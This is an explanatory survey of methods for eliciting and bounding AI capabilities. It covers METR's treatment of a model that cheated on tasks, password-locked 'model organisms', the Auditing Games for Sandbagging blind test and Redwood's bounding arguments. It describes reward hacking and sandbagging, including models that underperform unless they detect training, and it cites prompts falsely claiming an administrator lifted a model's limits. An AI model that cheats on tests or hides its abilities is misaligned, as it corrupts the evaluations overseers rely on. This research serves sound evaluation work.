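| As failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR doesn't regard any of these figures as a robust measurement. Counting the cheating as success credits the model with tasks it didn't do as intended. Counting it as failure, which is METR's standard method, could make the result too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks as intended if it hadn't found a shortcut. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a model at this level. METR believed the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones, based on the long-term trend and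 other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared.

Only the figure that counts cheating as failure could serve as a lower bound, and only if METR caught nearly all of the cheating. A better solution is to fix the weakness in the test and rerun those tasks, which would show whether the model can do them without cheating.

METR believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. A prompt search could therefore increase cheating, because a prompt that leads to more cheating that the verifier misses gets a higher score, and the search keeps it. Evaluators should read a sample of the successful attempts under the winning prompt before reporting its score, and compare the rate of cheating with that under the original prompt.

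### Correct answers that nobody can pick out

With a good verifier, one correct answer among a thousand is enough. Without a good verifier, the user has to choose an answer some other way, such as by taking the most common one. Bay and Yearick prove that this kind of vote has a limit, which they call the modal ceiling.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, and spreads the remaining 30% over many other answers. In ten attempts, it gives the correct answer at least once 97% of the time. But if the final answer is chosen by a vote, meaning the most common answer wins, that wrong answer becomes more likely to win as the number of attempts grows. A vote over thousands of attempts is almost never right, so it is less accurate than a single attempt.

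If the wrong answers are scattered instead, so that none comes up more than 10% of the time, the correct answer wins the vote even though the model gives it in only 30% of its attempts. As the number of attempts grows, the vote's accuracy on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct.

Bay and Yearick measured the gap in the small Llama model's 256 attempts at each of the 500 mathematics problems mentioned earlier. A single attempt was right about 27% of the time. The model produced at least one correct answer for 88% of the problems, but a vote that picked the most common answer was right for only 45% and had stopped improving after about 64 attempts. On GSM8K, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one correct answer for every problem, and the vote was right for 87%.

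A user can also have another model score the answers and then take the highest-scoring one. This may work better or worse than a vote, depending on how well the scoring model distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

Voting across different prompts helps only if the prompts get different questions right. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, where the model had to judge whether the evidence supported a claim, one prompt solved every test question that any of the seven prompts solved, so no way of combining their answers could have beaten that prompt alone.

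The usefulness of one correct answer among many attempts depends on whether the user can identify it. Someone guessing a password finds out at once which attempt worked, so success in any attempt is the right measure. A person asking for medical advice can't tell which of 256 answers is correct. An evaluator should therefore report both the chance of at least one correct answer and the accuracy of the answer a realistic user would pick.

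### Answers and methods in the prompt

A search that sees the correct answers can write them into the prompt. In theory, there is no limit to what a prompt can supply. *Ask, and it shall be given* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that prompting is Turing-complete, meaning that the right prompt can make a single fixed Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, carry out any computation that a computer can.

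Qiu and colleagues designed this Transformer by hand. Its prompt is a program built from seven simple kinds of instruction, such as writing a 0 or a 1, moving to the next position, or jumping to another instruction. The model carries out the program one step at a time and records the steps in its output. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and as much output as the program needs, so it doesn't show that any existing model can do this.

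The result is still a problem for a loose definition of ability. This Transformer contains no knowledge of chess or mathematics and can only follow instructions, so whoever writes the prompt has to supply the rest. Yet if "the model can do it" meant only that some prompt makes the model do it, the Transformer would count as able to play perfect chess and find any proof that a computer could find. A useful definition therefore has to limit the prompt, as Greenblatt and colleagues do when they require a reasonable prompt that doesn't itself supply the ability.

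Limiting a prompt's length is not enough to keep it from containing a benchmark's answers. The answer key for 100 four-option questions is a string of 100 letters, which is shorter than many of the instructions that prompt searches produce. Qiu and colleagues point out that their prompts can't simply list the answers, because a prompt is finite and there can be infinitely many inputs, but a benchmark has a fixed number of questions.

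Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, found that nearly half of the words in the winning prompt written by GEPA were memorised answers to training questions. The prompt was for an agent that searches a collection of documents and writes a report with citations. The agent gets a reward between 0 and 1, which is zero if the answer is wrong and otherwise depends on the citations. GEPA's search for a prompt used 24 training tasks and 24 validation tasks.

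Lumer and colleagues also tested the prompt on 500 tasks about topics that appeared nowhere in the search. The reward rose by 0.079 on these tasks, from 0.702 to 0.781, compared with 0.202 on the validation tasks. They attribute the difference to the small validation set and a noisy grader. The answer key probably does not explain it, because the key did not raise the reward even on the exact training questions it covered. This may be because the agent could look up those answers anyway and still had to find sources to cite. On a test that checks only the answers, the same key might have raised the score a great deal.

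Testing on new questions, particularly about new topics, makes an answer key in the prompt useless. It doesn't expose a prompt that explains how to do the task, because a good method works on new questions too. Lumer and colleagues wrote their own version of the method in GEPA's prompt, and it reproduced most of the gain. What such a result shows about the model depends on where the method came from. If the tested model wrote it without outside help, as in the experiment by Wei and colleagues, the result shows that the model can both find the method and apply it. If a stronger model or a person wrote it, the result shows only that the tested model can follow it.

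The risk also depends on the feedback the search gets after each attempt. If the feedback is only pass or fail, 50 attempts can test at most 50 different answers, which is plenty for a multiple-choice question but almost useless for guessing a long random password. Detailed feedback can reveal much more. For example, if an error message states the expected output of a failed test, the proposer can copy that output into the next prompt.

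But removing the detail can lead the search to worse prompts. When Lumer and colleagues gave GEPA a single overall score instead of separate feedback on each part of the reward, the prompts it found did worse on new topics than the original prompt. An evaluator may therefore do better to keep the detailed feedback, then read the winning prompt, delete anything that looks like an answer, and run it again. The evaluator can also give the same prompt to a much weaker model. If that model's score rises to about the same level, the prompt probably contains most of the solution.

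### Conditions for a valid lower bound

A result found by search supports the claim that a model can do at least this well if it meets five conditions:

- *The successes are real.* A check that played no part in the search confirms the accepted answers, and someone has looked for cheating in the successful attempts.
- *Guessing doesn't explain them.* The model does clearly better than a guesser with the same number of attempts and the same feedback.
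- *The score comes from new attempts.* The evaluator chose the prompt before running it on the test tasks, and those tasks don't share answers or topics with the ones in the search. If the claim is about a single task, the evaluator has run the winning prompt on it again.
- *The prompt doesn't supply the ability.* It contains no answers, and any method in it came from the model under test or from help that the evaluator describes.
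- *The claim includes the cost.* It gives the number of attempts, the token budget and the way of choosing an answer.

A result that fails one of these conditions may still support a narrower claim. For example, a model that succeeds only when given an expert's method can carry out that method, which may be all an evaluator needs to know if users will have the same expert advice.

Even when all five conditions hold, the lower bound on the model's success rate is below its score. In the example of finding meeting dates, the model solved 30 of 40 new emails with the winning prompt, or 75%. A model with a true success rate of 61% would do at least that well about 5% of the time. The evaluator can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the model finds the date in at least 61% of such emails with that prompt. With 300 correct out of 400, the lower bound would be about 71%.

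## Tests on models with deliberately hidden abilities

When a search fails, either the model lacks the ability or the search missed it. With an ordinary model, an evaluator has no independent way to tell which. Researchers therefore build models whose abilities they already know. They take a model that can do a task, train it to fail unless the prompt contains a password, and check whether a method that doesn't use the password can bring the ability back.

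The score with the password shows what the method should find. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, measure success as

recovery = (score with the method − locked score) / (score with the password − locked score)

If a model scores 20% when locked, 60% with the password and 50% with a new prompt, the prompt has recovered 75% of the hidden ability.

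Locked models also stand in for models that sandbag, that is, perform below their ability on an evaluation, whether strategically or because of training. Clearer instructions may not improve such a model's performance. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes several ways sandbagging could arise. A developer might train a model to fail safety tests, or might try to remove dangerous knowledge but only hide it. A future model might also underperform strategically.

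### How a password lock works

Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer like a strong model when the prompt contained a password and like a much weaker one, usually Pythia-1B, when it didn't. Without the password, a locked model therefore makes the ordinary mistakes of a weak model instead of refusing or writing nonsense.

The password, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", appeared before and after the problem. In 80% of the training examples with weak answers, the prompt contained a wrong password, such as a list of chess moves or a remark about swordfish. This taught the model to respond to one particular sentence rather than to unusual text in general.

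Greenblatt and colleagues password-locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU. They then tried to recover the hidden abilities by training the models further without the password.

### One demonstration was often enough

On the three tasks with long answers, training on a single good answer often recovered most of the hidden performance, and training on 512 answers worked little better than training on four. On MMLU, which is multiple-choice, recovery took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a multiple-choice answer carries less information than a full solution and is easier to memorise.

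The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When Llama 7B, a weaker model, wrote the demonstrated answers, the locked model ended up better than Llama 7B but often well below its own hidden ability, no matter how many demonstrations it saw.

Training a locked model on demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also recovered its performance in the other branches, even when each branch had its own password.

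Some of this success may be due to weak locks. On two of the four tasks, training on a few of the weak model's own poor answers slightly raised the score, although those answers contained nothing worth learning. Apparently, almost any training weakened the lock a little. The effect was much smaller than the gain from good demonstrations, so it can't explain most of the recovery.

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers but no demonstrations. In one version, they had the model answer 640 problems per round and trained it on the best 64 answers. After up to 50 rounds, this recovered most of the ability to write code and explain mistakes, if the locked model was right often enough at the start.

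Reinforcement learning worked less well on mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B rarely solves a competition problem, so there were few correct answers to reward. It failed completely on a model locked to produce random tokens. Training first on a few mediocre demonstrations often helped, since it gave the model some early successes. Prompt searches that build on a model's own successes have the same weakness when those successes are rare.

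### A lock that held against prompting

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their models are a poor test of prompting, because they made no special effort to make the locks resist it. Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues (2025) built a more resistant lock in *The Elicitation Game* by adding a second round of training called circuit breaking.

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Tan and colleagues explain that circuit breaking trains the model to push those numbers away from their original values in the middle layers whenever the password is missing. The disruption grows from layer to layer.

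Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting, fine-tuning, and steering, which changes a model's internal numbers while it runs, as ways of recovering the hidden ability. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the ability of both ordinary password-locked models and circuit-broken ones. Steering largely failed on the circuit-broken models. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken models.

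The length of the answers may explain why prompting worked on one task and not the other. Suppose a prompt weakens the lock enough for the model to get each step right 99% of the time. The model would then nearly always pick the right letter on a multiple-choice test, but it would complete a 200-step program only 13% of the time. If this is right, a prompting method that reveals hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions could still miss them on long tasks, which matter more in evaluations for dangerous abilities.

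Steering, which changes a model's internal values, can work well on simpler locks. Tan and colleagues tested it on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, using easy science questions. For locks made by prompting, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, steering at a single layer restored the ability in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. Steering failed at every layer of the circuit-broken models, but inserting the internal values that the password would have produced restored the ability in those models too.

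An evaluator without the password couldn't have copied either method directly. Tan and colleagues worked out the first change by comparing locked and unlocked runs on 40 questions, and the second used values stored from a run with the password. Their results show where the lock is in the model, but they don't test whether someone without the password could find it.

### A blind test with five models

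In the experiments so far, the researchers knew that the model had a hidden ability to recover. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at AISI, set up a game in which the evaluators did not know whether a model was hiding an ability. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

The red team locked two models, Cedar and Oak. Cedar imitated a smaller model on most tasks unless the prompt began with a password of three rarely used tokens. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, was 75% when locked and 90% with the password. Oak was locked only on the cybersecurity puzzles of InterCode CTF, where it scored 28% when locked and 41% when unlocked. Indenting the lines of the prompt's tool list by two spaces instead of the usual four unlocked Oak. A search that only reworded the instructions would not have included this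 change.

The other three models were honest, but the red team made them look suspicious. The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activity, then another 80 hours in which it could also train the models.

| Model | What the red team had done | Verdict before training | Verdict after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Locked it on most tasks | Honest (wrong) | Sandbagging (right) |
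| Oak | Locked it on InterCode CTF | Sandbagging (right) | Honest (wrong) |
| Baobab | Taught it to overuse double negatives | Sandbagging (wrong) | Sandbagging (wrong) |
| Maple | Taught it to switch languages at times | Sandbagging (wrong) | Honest (right) |
| Yew | Padded a small model with layers that do nothing | Sandbagging (wrong) | Sandbagging (wrong) |

The blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it was confident that Cedar was the only model fit for release.

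### Sixteen prompts that should not have helped

Most of the first-phase verdicts came from trying different prompts. Besides giving the models worked examples, the blue team added system prompts to the usual instructions. The main analysis covers 16 of them:

| Kind of prompt | Number |
|---|---|
| Instructions to do badly | 3 |
| A prayer and two selections of psalms | 3 |
| Encouragement to reason carefully or try harder, some with rewards or threats | 5 |
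| False claims that an administrator had lifted the model's limits | 2 |
| Instructions to answer as a famous expert, such as Richard Feynman | 3 |

The blue team gave task-specific advice the lowest priority because good advice also helps honest models, although an evaluator looking for a model's best performance would start there. A psalm doesn't help answer a physics question, so the team reasoned that if a psalm raised the score, the change from the usual prompt had probably disrupted a lock hiding the model's ability. An improvement after an instruction to do badly would be even more suspicious.

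This reasoning turned out to be wrong. Many prompts, including texts unrelated to the task, raised the scores of honest models as much as those of locked ones, or more. Cedar gained less from prompting than Yew did. The blue team had an honest reference model, but different models responded to different prompts, so it was a poor guide to what was normal. Taylor and colleagues later compared all the results and found no significant difference in average gain between tasks where a model was sandbagging and tasks where it wasn't.

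Chance made the gains harder to interpret. If a model scores about 50% on a 100-question test and none of 16 prompts has any real effect, the best prompt will still score about 9 points above the average when the errors are independent. The blue team correctly suspected Oak after one prompt raised its InterCode CTF score by 8 points, but a gain of that size is weak evidence after so many trials. In a practice game, a different prompt raised a locked model's GPQA score by a statistically significant 10 points, but the gain did not consistently reappear when the team reran the test.

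Worked examples also caused a false alarm. Maple won or drew about 5% of its tic-tac-toe games. After the blue team showed it a successful game, the rate rose to 48%, which the team took as strong evidence of sandbagging. Part of the gain came from seeing how to use the game's tools correctly. The opponent also played the same way every time, so Maple could succeed by copying the moves in the example.

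Prompting was more informative when Taylor and colleagues compared each model with the original the red team had made it from. Prompts generally improved the locked models' performance more than that of their originals. However, an outside evaluator would rarely have an equally capable copy that is known not to be hiding abilities.

### What training revealed, and the false alarms

In the second phase, the blue team trained each model it had time for on one successful attempt by a stronger Claude model. The team made many passes over that example and kept the version that scored highest on the evaluation. This raised Cedar's scores above its scores with the password, and the team changed its verdict.

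The team ran out of time to try this on Oak with an InterCode CTF example. When Taylor and colleagues tried it after the game, Oak gained about 35 points, although its password added only 13. The formula above puts the recovery at about 270%. Training therefore did more than restore the hidden ability. It may also have corrected weaknesses that Oak had even with the password, since it still scored below the original model when unlocked. Keeping the version with the best evaluation score also means that some of the gain is luck.

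Training also raised the scores of honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA, which wrongly convinced the blue team that it was sandbagging. The honest reference model gained 10 points on part of BIG-Bench Hard. A large gain after training was therefore not proof of sandbagging, though it was better evidence than a gain from prompting.

These gains are false alarms in a test for sandbagging, but an evaluator who wants to know what the model can do should count them, as long as training brought out an existing ability. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest that removing sandbagging may be more practical than detecting it. They recommend training on examples of the evaluation task, which would also correct for poor elicitation.

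The training examples have to come from a task on which the model is locked. Training Cedar on a GPQA question raised its InterCode CTF score by 17 points because the same lock covered both. Training Oak on other tasks did not change its InterCode CTF score, because Oak performed normally on everything except the CTF puzzles and so had no lock to remove on those tasks. Greenblatt and colleagues saw much better transfer between subjects, but their model was also locked on the subject that supplied the examples.

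The blue team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, a method that had recovered hidden abilities in *The Elicitation Game* and other earlier work. It produced no improvement, perhaps because the earlier training examples were more similar to the tests.

The game had only one blue team and two locked models made from the same original, too few to estimate how often each method would succeed. It does show that a competent team can spend weeks of working time on prompts and transcripts and still clear the wrong model.

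### How little training it takes

When fine-tuning raises a score, an evaluator has to decide whether it brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out that the two can look alike, because both can start from the same low score and improve with more examples. Limiting how much the model can change during training is one way to tell them apart.

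*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a model with no fine-tuning and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% of the gap took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions.

At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store 200 bytes, about as much as two or three lines of text. That is far too little to hold a new skill such as algebra, so most of what the training brought out must already have been in the model. But nobody created the gap in this experiment by hiding an ability. A model without fine-tuning may continue a question instead of answering it, and a few parameters might be enough to correct that. The result shows how small a change can bring out an ability, but not that training 100 parameters would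 unlock a password-locked model.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, used limited training to look for hidden behaviours and compared one result with a large prompt search. That search had found prompts that made an open Qwen model falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs.

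Kane and colleagues trained the Qwen model separately on examples of each behaviour, adjusting only 5% of the parameters in a small add-on to the model. They then divided the resulting score by the score after training the whole add-on. The ratio was 0.64 for the false claims about code and zero for the other two behaviours. Limited training separated the three behaviours in the same way as the prompt search, without the need to find the right prompts.

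The amount of training has to be right, because with too few trained parameters the model learns nothing, and with too many it learns any behaviour and the difference disappears. Kane and colleagues studied what models tend to do, not what they are able to do. They also knew in advance which behaviour the search had found, and did not compare their method with others in a realistic audit.

### From locked models to ordinary ones

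An ability locked behind a password can be harder to elicit by prompting than one a model simply fails to show, because a nearly correct password may not raise the score at all. Sensible advice, such as a request to reason step by step, often helps with ordinary failures. A prompt search could therefore fail on locked models and still find most of the abilities that ordinary prompts miss in other models.

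Fine-tuning may work more easily on locked models than on ordinary ones. Greenblatt and colleagues trained their models to do the task well whenever the password appeared, so good answers were unusually easy to elicit. An ability that a model learned incidentally might take many more examples to bring out. For this reason, they consider their results less informative about ordinary elicitation failures than about deliberate sandbagging.

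The timing of the lock also affects how many examples a model needs to recover. In a small experiment with simple number puzzles, Greenblatt and colleagues found that models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples as models locked afterwards to recover to the same extent. Both groups still recovered with a small number of examples.

Strategic sandbagging could be harder to remove than either kind of lock. Taylor and colleagues describe a model that answers well whenever it detects that it is in training and underperforms elsewhere, so training has nothing to correct. A model could also fail so consistently that reinforcement learning never finds a good answer to reward. However, a model that has to reason about when to underperform may reveal this in the text it writes. Cedar and Oak had no such reasoning, because the red team had trained them directly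 to perform poorly.

Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that opening an easy lock is better evidence that the lock is weak than that the method is good. They rate earlier password-locked models as only partly resistant to prompting and not resistant to training. They also point out that if making a harder lock destroys the ability, the method will be wrongly faulted for not recovering it. Their own test models find faults in computer code and withhold the difficult ones. The researchers can confirm that the ability survives because the correct answer still appears in the model's private reasoning, which is hidden from the elicitation methods.

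One of Finke and colleagues' tests resembles iterative prompt resampling. A weaker model, which could find only about 8% of the difficult faults itself, questioned the locked model for ten rounds. This drew out withheld answers from the early versions, but the strongest version, which had been trained specifically against this kind of questioning, resisted it. All ten rounds took place in one conversation, so the test doesn't show how well a longer search would work if it started a new conversation with a rewritten prompt after each failure.

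## What would justify calling a result an upper bound

A failed search supports the claim "the model cannot do this" only if there is good reason to think a better search would fail too. Which reasons are good enough depends on the worry behind the test. If evaluators are worried about what people could get the model to do, they have to search at least as well as those people. If they are worried about what the model might do by itself after release, they have to show that it wasn't holding back.

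Redwood Research treats these as separate tasks, which it calls human-bounding and generalization-bounding elicitation. Both are part of a longer procedure for putting an upper limit on harm. The developer chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of security holes a model inserts into the company's code each month. It builds test tasks that resemble the harmful ones, estimates the best performance the model could reach on them, and uses that estimate to work out how much harm the model could do. A prompt search helps only with estimating the best performance, so even a developer with a sound upper bound on a test score must also argue that the test resembles the harmful tasks.

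### Bounding what people could get from a model

In human-bounding elicitation, a red team stands in for the people who might misuse the model. If the team is better at elicitation than those people and still fails, they would probably fail too. Redwood gives the example of a red team of 100 full-time contractors, which is probably larger and more skilled than the group of lone terrorists who might use the model.

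Redwood accepts that a red team can't match the whole open-source community, but points out that the team can read everything the community publishes. Since a lone terrorist can read only the same material, the team keeps its advantage over him. The evaluator can therefore make a claim about one group of users even when no claim about all users would be credible.

A claim that a result is an upper bound goes out of date, because a new prompting method or better agent software could raise the model's performance soon after the test. Redwood suggests forecasting these improvements or rerunning the evaluation at intervals as methods advance. Rerunning it protects people only while the developer keeps the model secure on its own servers, where it can add restrictions if it finds a danger in a new test. A developer that has published a model's parameters can't take the copies back, so it would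 have to forecast how far elicitation will improve for as long as people use them.

### Bounding what a model might do on its own

A model might also do something in deployment that it failed to do in the test, because the inputs there bring out different behaviour. Comparing the red team's skill with that of users doesn't rule this out, since the behaviour can appear without any user looking for it.

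On Redwood's account, prompting a helpful-only model is enough if sandbagging is unlikely. A developer who can't establish that can train the model on some dangerous tasks and test it on others. For the test result to serve as an upper bound, three things have to be true:

1. *The model also underperforms on the training tasks.* Otherwise the training has nothing to correct. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly picks five for training. One of the other five tests whether the model can secretly cooperate with another AI system. If the model sandbags only on that task, the training never touches the problem.
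2. *The training penalises underperformance.* People who grade the answers may not recognise a poor effort on a task that the model can do better than they can. People who write example answers may use methods that don't suit the model. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human participants did, so a model trained to imitate those people might do worse than it could.
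3. *The penalty removes the underperformance.* A developer may have too few examples for this. A model might also avoid trying its best strategies during reinforcement learning, so that the training never rewards them. Redwood's suggested remedy is to tell the model which strategy to try and check that it does so.

Another weakness of training on human-written examples is that a model may be able to distinguish its own preceding text from a person's. It could then imitate the examples faithfully in training and still underperform when it writes a whole answer on its own. One remedy Redwood describes is to mix passages by people and by the model at irregular intervals, so that the model can't predict who will write the next words.

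Experiments on password-locked models test parts of this argument, but only for abilities that researchers have already seen the model use. Researchers must know how to elicit an ability before they can lock it and check whether training recovers it. Redwood regards the effectiveness of elicitation as a messy empirical question and expects these uncertainties to grow as models become more capable.

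### METR's procedure

METR's guidelines of March 2024 set out how an evaluator could get from a failed test to a statement about what the model can't do:

1. Give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, along with the best available agent software. The agent must at least be able to reason in writing, use a command line and keep track of a long task. If there are several versions of the model or the software, use the one that performs best.
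2. Run the development tasks and find out why the model fails. Fix the spurious failures, and try to overcome the others through training or better software.
3. Repeat this until no major type of failure remains, or until the team has dealt with the five most important types and new ones keep appearing.
4. Run the test tasks. If a failure is spurious, fix the problem and run the task again, continue from the point where it occurred, or count the run as a success. Do the same for any other type of failure that the team decided in advance to patch. Leave the rest as failures.
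5. Check for warning signs, and explain in writing why the model fell short on each test task.
6. Declare that the team knows of no easy way to improve the result dramatically. Ideally, have another team try.

The score depends heavily on how the evaluator classifies failures. Suppose a model solves 12 of 40 test tasks. Five of its failures are spurious, four come from habits that help on other tasks, and 19 are real. The raw score is 30%. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises it to 42.5%, and also counting the four from habits raises it to 52.5%. Some of those nine runs might have failed anyway, but an evaluator who wants an upper bound should err on the high side.

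When a model fails for lack of information, METR asks whether adding one piece of text to every prompt would solve the problem. If the model doesn't know the date or how its tools work, the failure is spurious, because the evaluator can include those facts every time, but if it needs a hint about one particular task, the failure is real. The guidelines therefore give credit for general advice that a prompt search finds, but not for advice written for a single test task. Wei and colleagues' method goes beyond what the guidelines credit by writing new advice after each failure, so a user who works that way might do better than the evaluator's score suggests.

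A bad habit is spurious if an attentive person with no special knowledge of the subject could notice and correct it, and if the mistakes mostly go in one direction. For example, an agent that always underestimates how hard tasks are probably needs only a reminder, but one that errs in both directions may lack judgement, which is harder to supply.

The guidelines also give warning signs, which matter especially when a model fails. Success rates should be close to 100% on the easiest tasks and fall towards zero on the hardest. If a model does badly even on easy tasks, the elicitation was probably poor, and its failures on hard tasks are weak evidence that it can't do them. If the score drops after the evaluator excludes or repeats some runs, someone may be gaming the test. METR also limits when the evaluator can dismiss a success as spurious. The evaluator should change and rerun such a task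 only if it has a clear bug, or if people now find it much easier than when METR first measured its difficulty.

A reviewer can check much of this by reading the records of the test runs. But in the final declaration, the evaluators have to state only that they know of no approach that would predictably produce a large improvement within a week. This is weaker than an upper bound on everything the model could do. METR accepts that if another team tried 100 strategies, one of them might produce such an improvement in that time.

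When METR published the guidelines, it had not confirmed by experiment that the three kinds of failure are distinct or respond to elicitation as expected. This matters most for the real failures, because the upper bound depends on those being hard to fix. In June 2026, METR still could not get a reliable upper limit for GPT-5.6 Sol from its test tasks alone, and relied on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores.

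### Safety margins

An evaluator can allow for undiscovered improvements by leaving a safety margin between the measured performance and the level at which the developer would have to act. Suppose that level is 50% on some test and the model scores 30%. The developer could still claim that the model is below that level if better elicitation could add 15 points, but not if it could add 25.

The size of the margin therefore depends on how much elicitation might still improve. METR's resources for testing autonomous abilities include a brief report on post-training enhancements, which are improvements that developers or users make to a model after its main training. The report outlines measurements of these enhancements that could help evaluators choose a margin. However, it dates from when GPT-4 was METR's reference model, so gains measured then may not be a reliable guide to current agents.

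AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power for training would. Even if that range still holds, its upper end is four times its lower end, which makes it hard to choose a margin. The gain also varies with the task. A margin based on the exam questions that Aali and colleagues used would have been far too small for the delivery notes on which Sadjoli and colleagues saw a score nearly triple.

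Evaluators can find out later whether their margins were large enough. METR recommends comparing the performance evaluators projected with what the model later achieves. If they allowed for 45% and someone gets 60% from the same model a year later, their next margin should be larger. This corrects the method over time, but by then the developer has already acted on the first estimate.

### What mathematical proofs can rule out

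A proof that no prompt could work would remove the need for a better search. In *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026) prove that a prompted model must make errors on some sets of tasks, regardless of its size or how much data it has.

Their argument starts from the fact that the user knows the task, while the model gets information about it only through the prompt. If the prompts can't distinguish all the possible tasks, the model will receive the same input for some different tasks. For example, suppose there are 20 equally likely tasks with 20 different answers, but the user can send only 10 different messages. The model can give only one answer to each message, so it can be right at most half the time.

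In an example from the paper, a patient's pain has a true severity between 0 and 1, but the patient reports it on a ten-point scale. All severities within an interval of 0.1 produce the same report. If they are equally likely, the best estimate is the middle of the interval, and its average squared error is

0.1² / 12, or about 0.0008

This error comes from detail that never reaches the model, so better communication can reduce it but more training can't. A 100-point scale would make the average squared error a hundred times smaller.

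Mguni and colleagues also prove a limit for restricted models. If a medical model is not allowed to report a risk above 50%, no prompt will make it report 80%, even when 80% is correct.

Neither result gives an evaluator an upper bound for an ordinary test. The communication limit disappears when the prompt fully identifies the task, as a well-written exam question should. Any remaining errors then come from the model, and the proof doesn't limit how many errors the model makes. The other limit assumes a restriction that holds under every prompt, so an evaluator applying it to a real model would have to show that no prompt gets around the restriction, which is the kind of claim the proof was supposed to replace.

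*LLM Capability Limits* (Liu, 2026), a preprint by a master's student, gives a simple case in which an upper bound holds for every prompt. If two equally common situations look identical to a system but require opposite answers, the system can't be right more than half the time on average. For example, a model that can't open a file can't know whether a random digit inside it is 0 or 1. More reasoning won't help, though a tool that opens the file would. An evaluator can use this argument to show that a task is impossible with certain tools and information, provided the prompt doesn't supply the missing information.

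When a system does have the necessary information, Liu proposes putting upper and lower bounds on its capability at a fixed budget. The strategies the evaluator has found give the lower bound. For the upper bound, the evaluator also has to know how close those strategies are to the best possible one. Suppose the best strategy found has a measured error rate of 40%, the measurement could be off by 3 points, and the best possible strategy is at most 5 points better. Then no strategy can have an error rate below 32%. But the mathematics takes the 5-point figure as given, and a prompt search doesn't provide it because the evaluator doesn't know how good the untried prompts are.

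Liu also shows why open-ended use is hard to cover. If 100 situations make up 90% of a system's use, testing those 100 thoroughly leaves only the other 10% uncertain. If every situation is new, and the evaluator assumes nothing about how situations resemble each other, no finite number of tests reduces the largest possible error. Evaluators avoid this conclusion by assuming that a model will do about as well on new tasks as on similar tasks they have tested. That assumption is reasonable for most failures, but not for deliberate sandbagging on a few important tasks.

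### What laws and company policies require

AISI's protocol is a checklist for its own researchers. Before an experiment, they choose a baseline, decide how to analyse the results and run a pilot study. They also check that information from the test hasn't leaked into the tasks they use for tuning. They record their results, including techniques that didn't help, in a common format. AISI does this partly to avoid repeating work, but a record of failed techniques is also the main evidence for an upper bound. AISI acknowledges that elicitation is still partly a craft, and that methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks. A technique that failed on one model may therefore need to be tried again on the next.

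The EU's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. They can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice. According to *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, the Code requires state-of-the-art evaluations relevant to the risk in question. This standard rises as methods improve, so a search that meets it one year may not meet it the next.

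The Code also requires developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, object that it doesn't explain what this means in practice, and propose three levels:

| Access | What the evaluator can do | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read the outputs | Minor updates and low-risk models |
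| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible tokens | Large improvements in ability |
| White-box | Also examine the model's internal activity and fine-tune it | Release decisions that depend on the evaluation |

An outside evaluator therefore needs white-box access to follow Redwood's argument for training, but many get much less. Charnock and colleagues report that AISI and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rate limits may also prevent evaluators from making enough attempts for a statistically useful result. Developers have reasons to restrict access, since providing it takes staff time and increases the risk of leaks, but a short black-box test is a weak basis for claiming that a model lacks an ability.

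California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, a policy for identifying and managing severe risks. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, so the framework's exact wording matters. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria they adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%.

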